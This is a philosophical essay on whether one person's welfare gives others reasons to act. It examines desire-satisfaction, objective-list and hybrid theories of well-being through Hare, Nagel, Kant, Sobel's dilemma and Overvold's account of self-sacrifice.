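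Fehige and Wessels side with James. They believe that morality is essentially about welfare and that welfare is essentially about preferences. On their view, people are rational if they do what they believe will best satisfy their own preferences, and moral if they do what will best satisfy everybody's. As with hedonism, an egoist could accept the claim about welfare and reject the claim about morality. A preference utilitarian adds the premise, stronger than the promotion premise, that everybody's preferences count equally when anyone decides what to do.

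Hare offered an argument for this premise in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Suppose that Ben would slightly prefer not to climb into his attic. Hare's reasoning then applies to him as follows:

1. If Ben judges that he ought to leave the cello in the attic, he must accept that anyone in exactly this kind of situation ought to do the same.
2. So he must accept that if he were in Ann's position, with her desires, the owner of the cello ought to leave it in the attic.
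3. To know what being in Ann's position would be like, Ben has to imagine wanting to play as much as she does.
4. If he fully imagines this, he will now want someone to lend him the cello if he is ever in that position, and want it as strongly as Ann does.
5. So Ben now has two conflicting desires of his own, and he can weigh them as he would any others.
6. The desire to borrow the cello is stronger than the desire not to climb into the attic, so he can't sincerely judge that he ought to leave it there.

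If the loan affects other people, Ben has to imagine being in each of their positions too. He can then sincerely make only the judgement that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

Hare's argument is the best we have for a reason to satisfy other people's desires in general. It applies to ambitions as well as pains. It adds premises about moral judgement (line 1) and imagination (line 4) to the facts about what people want, instead of assuming that satisfying desires is simply good. Neither premise is part of a theory of welfare. The argument would work just as well if satisfying Ann's desires did nothing for her welfare, because it appeals directly to those desires.

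Nagel would object that a principle can apply to everyone without being agent-neutral. Ben could accept that everyone has reason to pursue his or her own ambitions and little reason to promote anyone else's. He could also accept that if he were in Ann's position, he would have reason to want the cello but its owner would have little reason to lend it. Nagel observes that Hare ties moral judgements to what we would want to *happen* when we consider a question from every point of view, not to what we would think people had reason to *do*. Hare could reply that once Ben has really imagined wanting the cello, he won't sincerely accept a principle that would leave him without it.

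So Hare and Nagel disagree mainly about line 4. Hare thinks that if Ben fully understands Ann's desire, he will acquire a matching desire about the imaginary case. Nagel thinks that Ben can understand Ann's point of view without adopting it. Line 4 seems right about pain, since it's hard to imagine being burned without wanting someone to help you if it happened. But you could vividly imagine waking up with an intense craving for Parfit's drug and still want nobody to give it to you. Hare might say that you haven't fully imagined the craving, or that you are weighing it against other desires. The first reply seems wrong, because former addicts know what a craving is like and may be especially anxious that nobody satisfy theirs. The second explains their attitude only if they also have a matching desire for the drug, and it isn't obvious that they do.

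Even if line 4 is true, Ben could avoid the conclusion by making no moral judgement about the cello. Hare accepts that someone can consistently do this. His argument therefore doesn't give everyone a reason, though it may still move people who care whether they act rightly.

It is also hard to compare the strength of different people's desires. Ben can probably tell that Ann cares more about playing than he does about the attic, but other cases are closer. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a method rather like Hare's. As Adler explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), Harsanyi thought a spectator could rank the lives that different people might lead by imagining herself in each person's place. John Broome argues in *Preferences* that this doesn't work if people's preferences show only how they rank things. If he is right, preference utilitarians need some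 other way to measure how much people want things before they can give everyone's desires equal weight.

### Desires that people don't choose

Nagel's view avoids most of these difficulties, because he doesn't think everyone has a reason to satisfy other people's desires in general. But he needs to separate adopted desires from involuntary ones. Ann didn't decide to want to play the cello. She may have heard a concert on the radio and couldn't stop thinking about it. In Fehige and Wessels's collection, Elijah Millgram argues that people can't normally come to have a desire just by deciding to. If so, Nagel must mean something weaker by "adopted", perhaps that a person chooses to develop an interest and give it a place in her life. The would-be pianist does this by practising, but many other desires aren't clearly adopted or involuntary.

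Suppose that Leo loves caviar because he used to work in a hotel kitchen, where leftover caviar was often all he had to eat. He didn't choose this taste, so the neutral reading should apply to him. Yet Nagel says that many personal tastes may have no standing from an objective point of view. He groups them with the desire to run twenty-six miles without stopping, which he finds completely alien. If Ben has a tin of caviar that he doesn't want, he seems to have a reason to give it to Leo. But that is because Leo would enjoy it, and chocolates would be just as good a gift if Leo liked them as much. If Leo still craved caviar but no longer enjoyed it, Ben would have much less reason to give him any.

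Addiction is a clearer case of an involuntary desire, and a craving can be as hard to ignore as a headache. In Parfit's example, the desire for the drug becomes painful after an hour, which gives everyone a reason to prevent the pain. But suppose the desire simply fades after an hour if the addict doesn't fulfil it. A stranger passing the chemist would then seem to have no reason to pick up a dose, even though the desire is just as strong and involuntary. On the neutral reading, the stranger could at least help by curing the addiction instead, which seems better. But if the craving never hurts and always soon fades, it is not clear why the stranger should do anything about it.

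Many philosophers would say we should discount the addict's desire *because* it is involuntary. Fehige and Wessels note that people often give less weight to preferences with "a fishy history", such as those caused by drugs or brainwashing. They add that some people seem to distrust any preference that merely happens to a person. But Nagel's rough division implies that involuntary desires give reasons to more people than adopted ones do. This is plausible for the desire to be rid of a headache, but that may be because headaches hurt.

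A religious vocation is an even harder case. A woman might feel from childhood that God is calling her to be a nun, never experience this as a choice, and at times wish the feeling would go away. If we classify her desire by how she came to have it, it belongs with headaches. But Nagel also says that anyone can see a headache is bad, whatever the sufferer's values, and her vocation isn't like that. Her atheist neighbour thinks nobody is calling her. He can see how much her vocation means to her without thinking he has any reason to help pay for the convent's new roof. Scanlon raises a similar doubt about a man who wants help to build a monument to his god.

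So the nun's desire is involuntary, but its value depends on her own point of view. Nagel should probably say that this dependence is what matters, and treat her vocation like the pianist's ambition. That would also explain why an addict's craving gives strangers so little reason to act unless it hurts. But then one person's desires seem to give other people rather limited reasons. If the convent has to close, the neighbour has a reason to care that she is unhappy, but none to care that she has lost the life she felt called to live.

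The neighbour does have a reason to oppose a law that would close all convents. On Nagel's view, everyone has reason to care about other people's freedom to live as they choose, and the neighbour can see the value of this freedom without sharing the nun's beliefs. If he thinks it would be good for her to have this freedom whether or not she wants it, he is no longer relying on a desire theory of welfare.

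## Objective goods

Objective-list theorists hold that things like knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them. The neighbour who opposes a ban on convents may think the same about the nun's freedom. This view seems to make it easier to explain why other people should help. The neighbour saw no value in the nun's vocation because he didn't share her beliefs, but he can see what is good about friendship without sharing anyone's beliefs. If friendship is good for people regardless of what they want, perhaps everyone has a reason to promote it.

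### The objective egoist

"Knowledge is good for everyone" can mean that each person benefits from his or her own knowledge. It can also mean that everyone has a reason to want each person to have knowledge. An objective list supports only the first claim, as we can see by imagining an egoist who accepts the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that an account of self-interest can be objective, so that it consists in states such as virtue or knowledge, whose value doesn't depend on anyone's desiring them. An egoist who accepts such an account can hold the following principle:

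- For every person p and every act A: if A will bring *p* knowledge, friendship or achievement, then p has a reason to promote A.

He doesn't think this depends on what anybody wants. When Ann is depressed and has lost interest in the cello, he can tell her that she has a reason to play and is wrong to deny it. But he thinks Ben has no reason to help her, because her playing would bring Ben nothing on the list.

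The perfectionist explanation of why things are on the list does not rule this egoist out. Perfectionists, in the narrow sense of the word, think that certain capacities are fundamental to human nature, and that knowledge and the other goods are good because they develop this nature to a high degree. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) points out that perfectionists disagree about reasons. Some derive everything a person should do from a basic directive to pursue her own perfection. Others think that each of us has just as basic a reason to promote other people's perfection as our own. Both groups can accept the same list and the same explanation of it, so neither the list nor the explanation settles their disagreement.

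Egoistic perfectionists needn't be selfish in the ordinary sense. They can include justice and benevolence in each person's good. Ben then has a reason to lend Ann his cello because this would be generous, and being generous is part of *his* perfection. But if someone else lends Ann a cello first, on this view Ben has a reason to regret missing a chance to perfect himself, whereas a generous person would just be pleased for her.

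This example also suggests a more serious difficulty for egoism. A generous person treats Ann's good as a reason to help her. If he is right, egoism is false, so the egoist must say he is mistaken. But it would be odd if a disposition to make this mistake were one of the best things a human life can contain. The egoist could reply that some admirable traits involve illusions, as a mother's devotion may involve thinking her children cleverer than they are. This reply is consistent, but a list that leaves out benevolence would suit the egoist better. Philosophers disagree about whether benevolence belongs on the list. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and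 autonomy, and argues that living a morally good life is not a further element.

### Why something is on the list

Fletcher compares a list of goods to the Ten Commandments, which identify wrong acts but don't explain what makes them wrong. The divine command theory, on which acts are wrong because God forbids them, explains what makes acts wrong but doesn't identify which acts are wrong. So we can ask a list theorist what makes knowledge good for Ann, and Ben's reason to promote her welfare may depend on the answer.

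One answer is that it is simply good that people know things. If we should promote what is simply good, as Moore and Hurka believe, then everyone has a reason to promote knowledge. *Perfectionism* (Hurka 1993) describes a broad form of perfectionism on which the right act is whatever most promotes objective human goods such as knowledge, achievement and deep personal relations, no matter whose they are.

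Suppose Carl is a gifted student who will master the Bach suites if Ben lends him the cello, while Ann will only ever manage a few folk tunes. Hooker agrees with Hurka that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones. If Ben's reason for lending the cello is to promote achievement, he should lend it to Carl. This may well be the right decision, but Ann's welfare as such plays no part in it. The decision depends on how much achievement there is, and Ann matters only as one of the people in whose lives it might occur.

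A believer in simple goodness could reply that the difference is merely verbal. If each good thing benefits the person who has it exactly as much as it is simply good, then the same acts will promote both achievement and welfare, just as Hurka's two hedonists would do the same things. But a thing's simple goodness may not match its benefit to the person who has it. Hooker thinks that knowing important facts about yourself contributes more to your welfare than knowing general truths of physics, and that it matters more for you to know your own failings than other people's. If we ranked knowledge by how extended and explanatory it was, without asking whom it was for, physics would surely come first. We could instead say that self-knowledge is simply better than physics, but then we seem to be working out how good knowledge is from how much it benefits people, when simple goodness was supposed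 to explain the benefit.

Alternatively, it may just be a basic fact that knowledge is good for people. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) argues that goods such as loving relationships, meaningful knowledge and autonomy benefit people directly, and that the theory needn't identify any underlying feature they share. Critics sometimes call such a list arbitrary. Fletcher replies that hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people either, and that desire theorists are no better at explaining why getting what we desire benefits us.

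This seems a fair defence of the list, but it doesn't help Ben. If it is a basic fact that knowledge is good for Ann, that is a fact about Ann, and a list theorist would have to add that what is good for her gives other people reasons. He might say that this is a separate basic fact, and perhaps it is.

The method list theorists use to choose goods confirms this. Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good, and asks which would benefit the person living it more. If the life with more friendship would, and nothing else explains why, friendship goes on the list. An egoist can follow the same procedure and get the same results, because it doesn't involve judging what anybody else has reason to do.

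We could test other people's reasons in a similar way. Imagine that Ben can add some good to Ann's life by pressing a button, with no other effects on anyone. If the button would cure her headache, he clearly has a reason to press it. He probably also has a reason if it would let her master a difficult piece, although she might say that this was less of an achievement than mastering it herself. Now suppose the button would make her aware that she is rather vain. Hooker may be right that self-knowledge is good for her, but many of us would feel that her vanity was none of Ben's business. This may be because pressing the button would be intrusive, in which case his reason to press it is outweighed. But he may have no reason at all to press it, in which case the promotion premise is true of some items on the list and false of others.

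### Goods that leave people cold

Tom has no interest in geology. Ben, who knows a great deal about it, is sitting opposite him on a train passing through some remarkable rock cuttings. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, the promotion premise implies that Ben has some reason to explain the cuttings to Tom.

The example may make us doubt the premise, but it may also make us doubt that geology would do Tom any good. Railton thought that something is valuable for a person only if he would find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive, and that any other view gives us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo observes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers think Railton was right about something, but few agree about how to interpret him.

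Fletcher distinguishes two things that the objection might require:

- Something can't be good for a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it.
- Whether a person *has* the good in question depends on her favourable attitudes.

Hedonism doesn't meet the first requirement either. An ascetic may try to avoid all pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he nevertheless enjoys his porridge, hedonists must say that the pleasure is good for him, even though he wishes he weren't having it. So this requirement gives us no reason to prefer hedonism to a longer list.

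An objective list can meet the second requirement if we choose the items carefully. Friendship, for example, requires being fond of someone. Fletcher argues that every item on his list involves some favourable attitude, so nobody could have these goods in abundance and be entirely unmoved. He suggests that knowledge needn't be a separate item, since we may benefit instead from achieving our intellectual aims or exercising intellectual virtues. If that is right, Tom will gain nothing from a geology lesson that he merely sits through.

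This works well for friendship but less well for achievement. Fletcher says that achieving something involves aiming at it, and that aiming is at least something like a desire. But a boy may pass his piano exams with distinction after working hard for them only to please his father. He achieved his aim, yet he is as indifferent to playing the piano as Tom is to geology. Fletcher could say that the boy really wanted his father's approval, and that only gaining that approval counts. But the theory would then be close to the view that an achievement benefits someone only if he cares about it for its own sake.

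Desire theorists may not be able to avoid alienation either. Alwood argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory must allow that people can be alienated from their own well-being. If Ann wants to play well and does, but thinks she plays terribly, then on the simple desire theory she has something good that may give her no satisfaction.

Some people may find the alienation objection appealing because of an argument that starts from Williams's view about reasons and concludes that Ann's good must connect with her motives. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, states this argument as plausibly as he can and then rejects it. He argues that theories such as hedonism and desire satisfactionism are also incompatible with Williams's kind of view. If he is right, the argument works against either all theories of welfare or none of them.

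Railton requires only that Ann's good engage *Ann*. A theory could meet this requirement even if Ann's good didn't engage Ben at all. Nobody thinks this is an objection to a theory of what is good for Ann, but it means we can't explain Ben's reason to promote her good just by choosing a less alienating theory.

If Ben has a reason to help Tom, the objection does affect what he should do. On the train, he could lecture Tom, or he could point out one strange fold in the rock and see whether Tom asks about it. If Tom's interest is part of what would make the knowledge good for him, only the second approach is likely to help. A list theorist can therefore explain why it can be kind to interest someone in something he doesn't yet want, which is harder to explain on the simple desire theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest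 age. He is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he chooses to stay because he has no idea what such a life would be like. A friend who cared about him would surely have some reason to show him what working in the garden is like before he decides.

### What only she can do

People have to achieve many of the listed goods for themselves. Even if Tom becomes fascinated by geology, Ben can't understand it for him, and if Ben secretly finishes Ann's crossword, he doesn't add to her achievements. Kant thought that in one very important case this meant other people had no duty to help at all.

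Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, recognises two ends that we have a duty to adopt, namely our own perfection and the happiness of others. He says that we can't swap these round. I can't have a duty to pursue my own happiness, because a duty constrains us to adopt an end reluctantly, and everyone wants to be happy anyway. His argument that I have no duty to promote another person's perfection goes roughly like this:

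1. A person's perfection, as a person, consists in being able to set her own ends according to her own idea of duty.
2. Nobody else can do this for her.
3. I can't have a duty to do what only someone else can do.
4. So I can't have a duty to promote another person's perfection.

The first three lines are plausible, but they show only that I can't have a duty to *bring about* her perfection by myself. I might still promote it, as Ben can promote Ann's playing though only she can practise. Kant's own remarks suggest that people can affect each other's characters in a similar way. He thinks we have a duty not to tempt others into acts their consciences may later torment them for. He also thinks that poverty, like pain, is a great temptation to do wrong, and that a person may therefore have an indirect duty to avoid it. If he is right, Ben could make it easier for Ann to act well by helping her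 pay her rent.

Kant could say that Ben's end is really Ann's happiness, and that her perfection is still up to her. This may be right about moral perfection, which for Kant means doing one's duty *because* it is one's duty. An outsider who aimed directly at producing that motive would have to work around the person's own will. The claim is less convincing about the other part of perfection, cultivating our natural abilities, since teachers help people do that every day.

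Friendship raises a different problem. Ben can introduce Ann to people, but if he befriends her only because friendship is on the list of objective goods, she doesn't yet have a friend. Autonomy also depends partly on other people. According to Hooker, a person is autonomous to the extent that she has a variety of important options and makes choices that reflect values she has at some point considered. Others can provide the options, but if they also control her choices, she loses the autonomy they meant to give her.

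So we can keep the promotion premise for these goods, as long as the reason is to help someone get them and not to supply them ready-made. Kant argues for something like this premise. We can't help wanting others to help us when we are in need, so we treat ourselves as an end that they should have. But a principle requiring this of them can bind them only if it is a universal law, and then we must make other people our ends as well. An egoist who really would rather go without help than give any could resist this argument, although Kant would doubt that such a person exists. The argument depends on what we can will everyone to do, not on what happiness consists in.

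### For her own good

Critics worry that anyone who defends a list of objective goods must approve of forcing such goods on people. Suppose that the warden of Ann's block of flats believes in objective goods. Every evening at seven, he turns off the televisions in the common room and locks the door until the residents have heard a lecture on astronomy.

Objective list theories needn't permit imposing goods on people, because a list specifies only what is good for them. Fletcher remarks that if something would be good for you, it obviously doesn't follow that others may impose it on you. Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, goes further. She thinks that no theory of well-being by itself implies that we should make other people better off, and that we need a substantive theory of ethics for that. She also distinguishes judging that someone's life is going badly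 from telling him so. We may be right to think that a man is a coward even though it would normally be presumptuous to tell him.

But we can't defend the list theorist by pointing out that he might not believe everyone has a reason to promote what is good for others, because we are asking whether this is true. If he accepts this promotion premise too, he seems to think that the warden has at least some reason to lock the door. Badhwar also responds to this, arguing that imposing good values on people is self-defeating because people benefit from them only if they find them attractive enough to make them their own. In her view, the values most central to well-being are autonomy and "reality-orientation", a disposition to seek the truth about important matters and to live accordingly. Nobody can impose these, so we can only set an example, try to persuade people, and improve the conditions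 in which such traits develop.

This is often true, but not always. Plenty of adults are glad their parents made them practise the piano, and say they would never have come to love it otherwise. The warden might expect a few residents to become keen astronomers. If we still think he shouldn't lock the door, our reason must be something other than that he is bound to fail.

A list theorist could add autonomy to the list, as Hooker does. The locked door is then bad for the residents in one respect. But autonomy is only one item on the list, and good enough lectures might make up for a few lost evenings. Anyone who thinks the warden would still be acting wrongly needs a principle about how people may treat each other, not just another good to weigh.

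Other theories of welfare need this principle too. A hedonist who accepts the promotion premise has some reason to secretly put honey in the ascetic's porridge. A desire theorist may have some reason to hide Ann's cigarettes, if smoking will frustrate most of her other desires. Paternalism is a problem for any theory on which people can fail to pursue their own good, which is nearly every theory. It may be worse for list theorists, because they think people can be wrong about what is worth wanting as well as about how to get it.

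Kant suggests a useful compromise. Other people decide what belongs to their own happiness, but I may refuse to give them something that I don't think belongs to it, unless they have a right to it. So Ben could refuse to help a neighbour count blades of grass because he thinks it would do her no good, but he couldn't make her study astronomy instead. However, Kant can't have thought that people were always right about their own good, since he also finds merit in promoting the "true welfare" of people who don't recognise it as such. He calls this merit bitter because they are unlikely to be grateful.

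### Hybrid theories

The problems about alienation and paternalism arise when people don't want what is on the list. Many philosophers avoid such cases by adopting a hybrid theory that requires both objective value and enjoyment or desire. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, explores the view that being well off consists in taking pleasure in objective goods, where the pleasure involves believing that they are good. Badhwar defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life. She thinks it requires both good values and joy in them, so a person who delights in bad values lacks well-being.

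A hybrid theory of this kind makes the promotion premise more attractive. Under desire theories, it was unclear why Ben should help someone get what she wants if he sees no value in it, and under objective list theories, why he should help her get what is valuable if she has no interest in it. Neither problem arises if Ann loves playing and playing is worthwhile.

But requiring both conditions seems to leave out some real benefits. If a patient recovering from an operation enjoys an extremely silly quiz programme, a nurse surely has a reason to turn it on for him, and the obvious explanation is that he would enjoy it. Yet she may not be benefiting him at all if pleasure benefits us only when we take it in something objectively good. Hooker argues that innocent pleasure is good for people even when it comes from a false belief or a trivial achievement, and rejects the view that the elements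 of welfare have to be combined. Sarch similarly thinks that a whole life can be worth something to the person living it without any pleasure or pain if it is successful enough, or without any worthwhile successes if it is pleasant enough.

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, proposes that something is good for a person if she cares about it sufficiently and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes, or both. When her caring makes something good for her, he thinks the good is the thing she cares about, not the combination of caring about it and getting it. This fits the idea that Ben should promote Ann's playing while she wants to play, rather than give her new desires so that he can satisfy them.

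His theory allows that the nurse benefits her patient, but it makes the promotion premise harder to believe. If the nun cares about the convent's new roof in the right way, the roof is good for her, so her atheist neighbour has some reason to help pay for it. If geology has the right kind of value, Ben has some reason to explain the cuttings to Tom. In general, the more things a theory counts as benefits, the more reasons to help others we must accept if we accept the promotion premise. A theory that counts fewer benefits makes the premise easier to believe, but may imply that the nurse does not benefit her patient.

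Neither type of hybrid provides a new argument against egoism. An egoist can agree that enjoying something worthwhile is good for Ann, and say that this gives Ann an excellent reason to do it.

### What each account has to add

Satisfaction theorists and list theorists both need a premise that explains why one person's good should matter to other people. The premise could be that persons are worth caring for, that simple goodness is worth promoting, or that we can't consistently will to receive help without giving it. The first and third fit both kinds of theory equally well, but the appeal to simple goodness is more natural for list theorists.

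If Tom asks Ben why he is lending Ann the cello, and Ben says "Because she wants to play," Tom can ask why Ben should care about what she wants. "Because it will develop her abilities" seems to invite that question less, since Tom can see the value of this without sharing Ann's ambition. He can still ask why *her* abilities should matter to Ben. So both the objective theorist and the satisfaction theorist have to explain why Ann's welfare matters, but the satisfaction theorist also has to explain why an outsider should see value in her getting what she wants.

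Valerie Tiberius and Alicia Hall try to meet this second demand without a list. They hold that a person's life goes well when she is satisfied with it according to values that suit her emotional nature and that she would keep if she were better informed. In a passage Badhwar quotes, they say that when we wish someone a life that lives up to such values, we wish for "something necessarily worthwhile". Badhwar objects that a person's values could pass this test and still be worthless or even bad. He might live for special favours from the state, or for discriminating against some group. The rest of us would then have reason to hope that his life did not live up to his values.

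If Badhwar is right, satisfaction theorists who accept the promotion premise must exclude some satisfactions from it. List theorists can leave discrimination off the list, but they still face the problem if pleasure is on it, because people can take pleasure in discriminating. They could list only innocent pleasures, but they would then have to say that the prisoner would gain nothing from watching the recording of his explosion.

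## Desires for other people's good, and self-sacrifice

A person's welfare may include things that nobody else has a reason to promote, such as pleasure in discriminating against neighbours. Others may also have a reason to promote things for a person that are not part of her welfare, because people care about much more than their own good.

In Parfit's example, someone meets a sick stranger and wants the stranger to recover. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, sets the meeting on a train and adds that the recovery wouldn't seem to benefit the well-wisher even if he heard about it at once and had never stopped hoping for it. The recovery is well worth wanting, unlike counting blades of grass, but it is good for the stranger. Philosophers call this the scope problem for desire theories, because many things that people sensibly want seem to lie outside the scope of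 their own welfare.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. You could choose the forest without thinking that this would make you better off. Suppose Ruth, a young lawyer, has told her godfather Ben that she would choose the forest. Ben has some money to spend on her behalf, and he can either pay for a course that would give her career that boost or donate to a fund that is buying the forest. He doesn't care about forests himself. If the course would benefit Ruth and saving the forest wouldn't, the promotion premise gives Ben a reason to pay for the course but no reason to save the forest for her. Yet if he paid for the course and said he had done it for her sake, Ruth could fairly object that she had asked for the forest instead.

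### Sobel's dilemma

Sobel presents a dilemma for people who think that morality requires us to promote welfare, and that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. He assumes that the preferences are fully informed, so that we can set mistakes aside. The dilemma goes like this:

1. Either all of a person's preferences count towards her welfare, or only some of them do.
2. If they all count, whatever she most prefers is best for her. She can't knowingly choose what is worse for her, so self-sacrifice is impossible.
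3. If only some of them count, she can care about things that are not part of her welfare.
4. In that case, we need to know why other people should promote only the things that are.

Line 2 implies that Ruth is looking after herself when she chooses the forest. It also makes moral motivation hard to understand. If everything Ruth cares about has already been counted in working out what is best overall, she has nothing left to make her care about the result when it differs from what she wanted. Sobel notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow, quoting Abram Bergson, described a public official whose one aim is to carry out other citizens' values. Such an official could care about the result, but few people are like that.

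If only some preferences count, moral preferences are the obvious ones to leave out. A consequentialist could then say that nothing important is lost, because adding other people's welfare to Ruth's reflects her moral concern for them. But many preferences are neither moral nor about the person's own good. People want their country, team or department to do well, and may want this out of proportion to how much they would benefit. Sobel imagines wanting to maximise the welfare of everyone named David, a desire that would hardly be moral but wouldn't be self-interested either. Adding up everyone's welfare also leaves out some moral preferences. For example, some people think it wrong to kill one person to save several, and prefer that nobody do so.

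Hedonists avoid the first half of the dilemma, since they can say Ruth cares about the forest even though saving it won't give her pleasure. They still have to explain why Ben should promote her pleasure instead of what she cares about. But they may find this less embarrassing than a preference theorist would, because they never claimed to let people decide for themselves what matters.

### Dividing a cake

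Counting every preference can also be unfair to fair-minded people. Sobel takes an example from Allan Gibbard in which Iago and Desdemona have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona wants an equal split because she thinks it would be fair, not because she is fond of Iago or has a small appetite. She would eagerly eat the whole cake if the rest would otherwise go to waste.

Iago and Desdemona could compromise by splitting the difference between their first choices. Iago wants the whole cake for himself and Desdemona wants him to have half, so he would get three quarters. Any other compromise between these choices would also give him more than half. Gibbard thinks Desdemona should object, because her commitment to fairness isn't on a par with Iago's selfishness. But if all preferences count equally as part of a person's welfare, it is hard to see what her objection could be.

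Now suppose Desdemona believes that the right division is the one that gives her preferences and Iago's equal weight. She wants to do what is right, so when she learns that he should get three quarters, she comes to prefer that. But her new preference is part of her welfare, so she has to split the difference again. If *s* is the share she wants Iago to have, the next compromise gives him (1 + *s*)/2. His share therefore goes from 1/2 to 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16, and after *n* rounds it is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Sobel gives only the three quarters, but the rest of the series follows from his description, in which Desdemona's piece becomes "vanishingly small". The process ends only when she most wants Iago to have the whole cake.

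When Gibbard put this problem to Arrow, Arrow admitted it had always bothered him. He wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but he found it hard to state a coherent position. Sobel thinks the same problem can arise within one person's life. Suppose on Monday you want to spread the week's treats evenly, and on Tuesday you want them all for Tuesday. If we compromise between these preferences, we penalise you on Monday for being prudent.

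Sobel's solution is to ask Desdemona what she wants us to count as *her* claim. She thought we were asking how she would divide the cake if it were up to her. If she had known that we were going to combine her answer with Iago's, she would have given only her own claim and left fairness to the method of combining them. Since she would happily eat the whole cake, she can claim all of it. Iago claims all of it too, so the midpoint between their claims gives each of them half.

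People often have to distinguish these questions. When friends are choosing a film, "I'd like us to see the western" might mean that the western would be the best choice for the group, all things considered. It might also mean that the speaker votes for the western but is happy to go along with the majority. Desdemona honestly gave the first kind of answer, and we treated it as the second kind.

### Overvold's restriction

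If Desdemona had told us what was good for her, we could have divided the cake equally without asking what she wanted to claim. So a desire theorist might hope to escape the dilemma by finding the desires that are relevant to a person's welfare and ignoring the rest.

The best-known attempt is Overvold's (1980) *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, which criticises theories that identify a person's interest with what he most wants to do, all things considered. According to Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Overvold thinks an act is a self-sacrifice only if the agent expects it to make him worse off, does it voluntarily, and rightly believes that he could do something better for him. If people who act voluntarily always do what they most want, and doing what they most want is best for them when they are informed, then no informed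 act can be a self-sacrifice.

*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) fills in the details of Overvold's main example. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons collect the money and have happy lives. If he had lived, he would have felt guilty about not paying for college, but would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life. He knows all this when he makes his choice. He clearly sacrifices himself, but the theories Overvold is criticising imply that he does what is best for himself.

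Overvold proposes that an outcome counts towards a person's self-interest only if it couldn't obtain at a time when he didn't exist. The father's sons can go to college without him, so his desire that they go doesn't count, but his desires about what he would do and enjoy over the next thirty years do. So he gave up a long life that would have been better for him.

Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, calls the suggestion ingenious but a bit counterintuitive. It seems to count some of the wrong desires. I can't keep my promise unless I exist, so my desire to keep it counts towards my welfare even if keeping it ruins me. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of wanting to help you learn to ride a bike. This desire is partly about me, but if I fulfil it by buying you an expensive bike, it would be odd to say that I benefit as much as I would from fulfilling any other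 equally strong desire about my own life. Even Desdemona's desire that she and Iago have equal shares counts, because she can't have a share unless she exists. Overvold later added that the person must want the outcome because of his own essential involvement in it. This seems to exclude Desdemona's desire, since her reason is fairness. The restriction also leaves out some desires that arguably should count. Heathwood thinks that if his heart's desire tonight is for his team to win, and it does, things went well for him in at least that respect.

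But even if Overvold has found exactly the right desires, why should other people promote only those? The insurance money might run out before the youngest son's final year, and an old friend of the father, who has never met the sons, could pay the remaining fees for the father's sake. This would be intelligible, and it would be strange to tell the friend that he had no reason to do it for the father's sake because the father didn't need to exist for his son to graduate. Overvold was explaining self-interest, and didn't claim that other people should promote only that. But anyone who combines his restriction with the promotion premise needs to explain why they should.

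### Adding up desires over a life

Heathwood argues that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any desires, if it judges each of a person's possible lives by how well it would satisfy the desires she would have while living it. The problem arises when the theory instead counts whichever life she prefers as the best for her. If the father had lived, he would have wanted and got many things over the years, and these would have outweighed his frustration about the fees. So the longer life would have been better for him, although he preferred the shorter one.

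Someone may object that if the father had vividly appreciated all this, he would have preferred the longer life. Heathwood replies that people often know they will be glad later if they go to the dentist now, and still don't want to go. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a life of luxury that she will come to want, but that will make everyone else miserable. She can see that this life would satisfy her desires much better than the alternative, in which she toils while others flourish, but she can't bring herself to choose the luxury.

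This is a good answer to Overvold, but it commits Heathwood to a summative theory, which Parfit rejects because it implies that you benefit from being addicted to a harmless drug. Parfit's global theory gives the right answer about the drug, but it appeals to what people want for their lives as a whole, and the father's case is a problem for that appeal. Parfit could reply that the father's desire for his sons to go to college isn't about his own life. He describes an exile who wants his children to do well, and says it isn't bad for the exile if an avalanche kills one of them without his knowing. But Parfit also says that it *is* bad for the exile if his children's lives go wrong because of how he brought them up, since he wanted to be a successful parent and that desire is about his own life. If the father in Overvold's example most wants to be a good father, and thinks that a good father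 would pay for college, he seems to get what he most wants for his own life by ending it, and we would then have to say that he sacrifices nothing.

Heathwood imagines Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it would be right. Since she chooses the soup kitchen and stays there, she presumably wants to be there more than at the disco. Heathwood's theory still allows that she has made a sacrifice, because it compares what she gets at the soup kitchen with what she would have got at the disco, given the desires she would have had at the disco. Once she was dancing, she might have wanted very much to hear the next song and hardly thought about the soup kitchen. If we stipulate instead that she would have spent the whole night wishing she were serving soup, it is no longer obvious that she has made a sacrifice.

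Another explanation, from Mariqueo-Russell, is that desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Alice might want to dance more than she wants to help, but act on the weaker desire. This allows for self-sacrifice even if we consider only her present desires. He also uses the idea to explain how severe depression can harm people. Ann may no longer feel like playing the cello but still want to play, and be worse off because her desire no longer motivates her.

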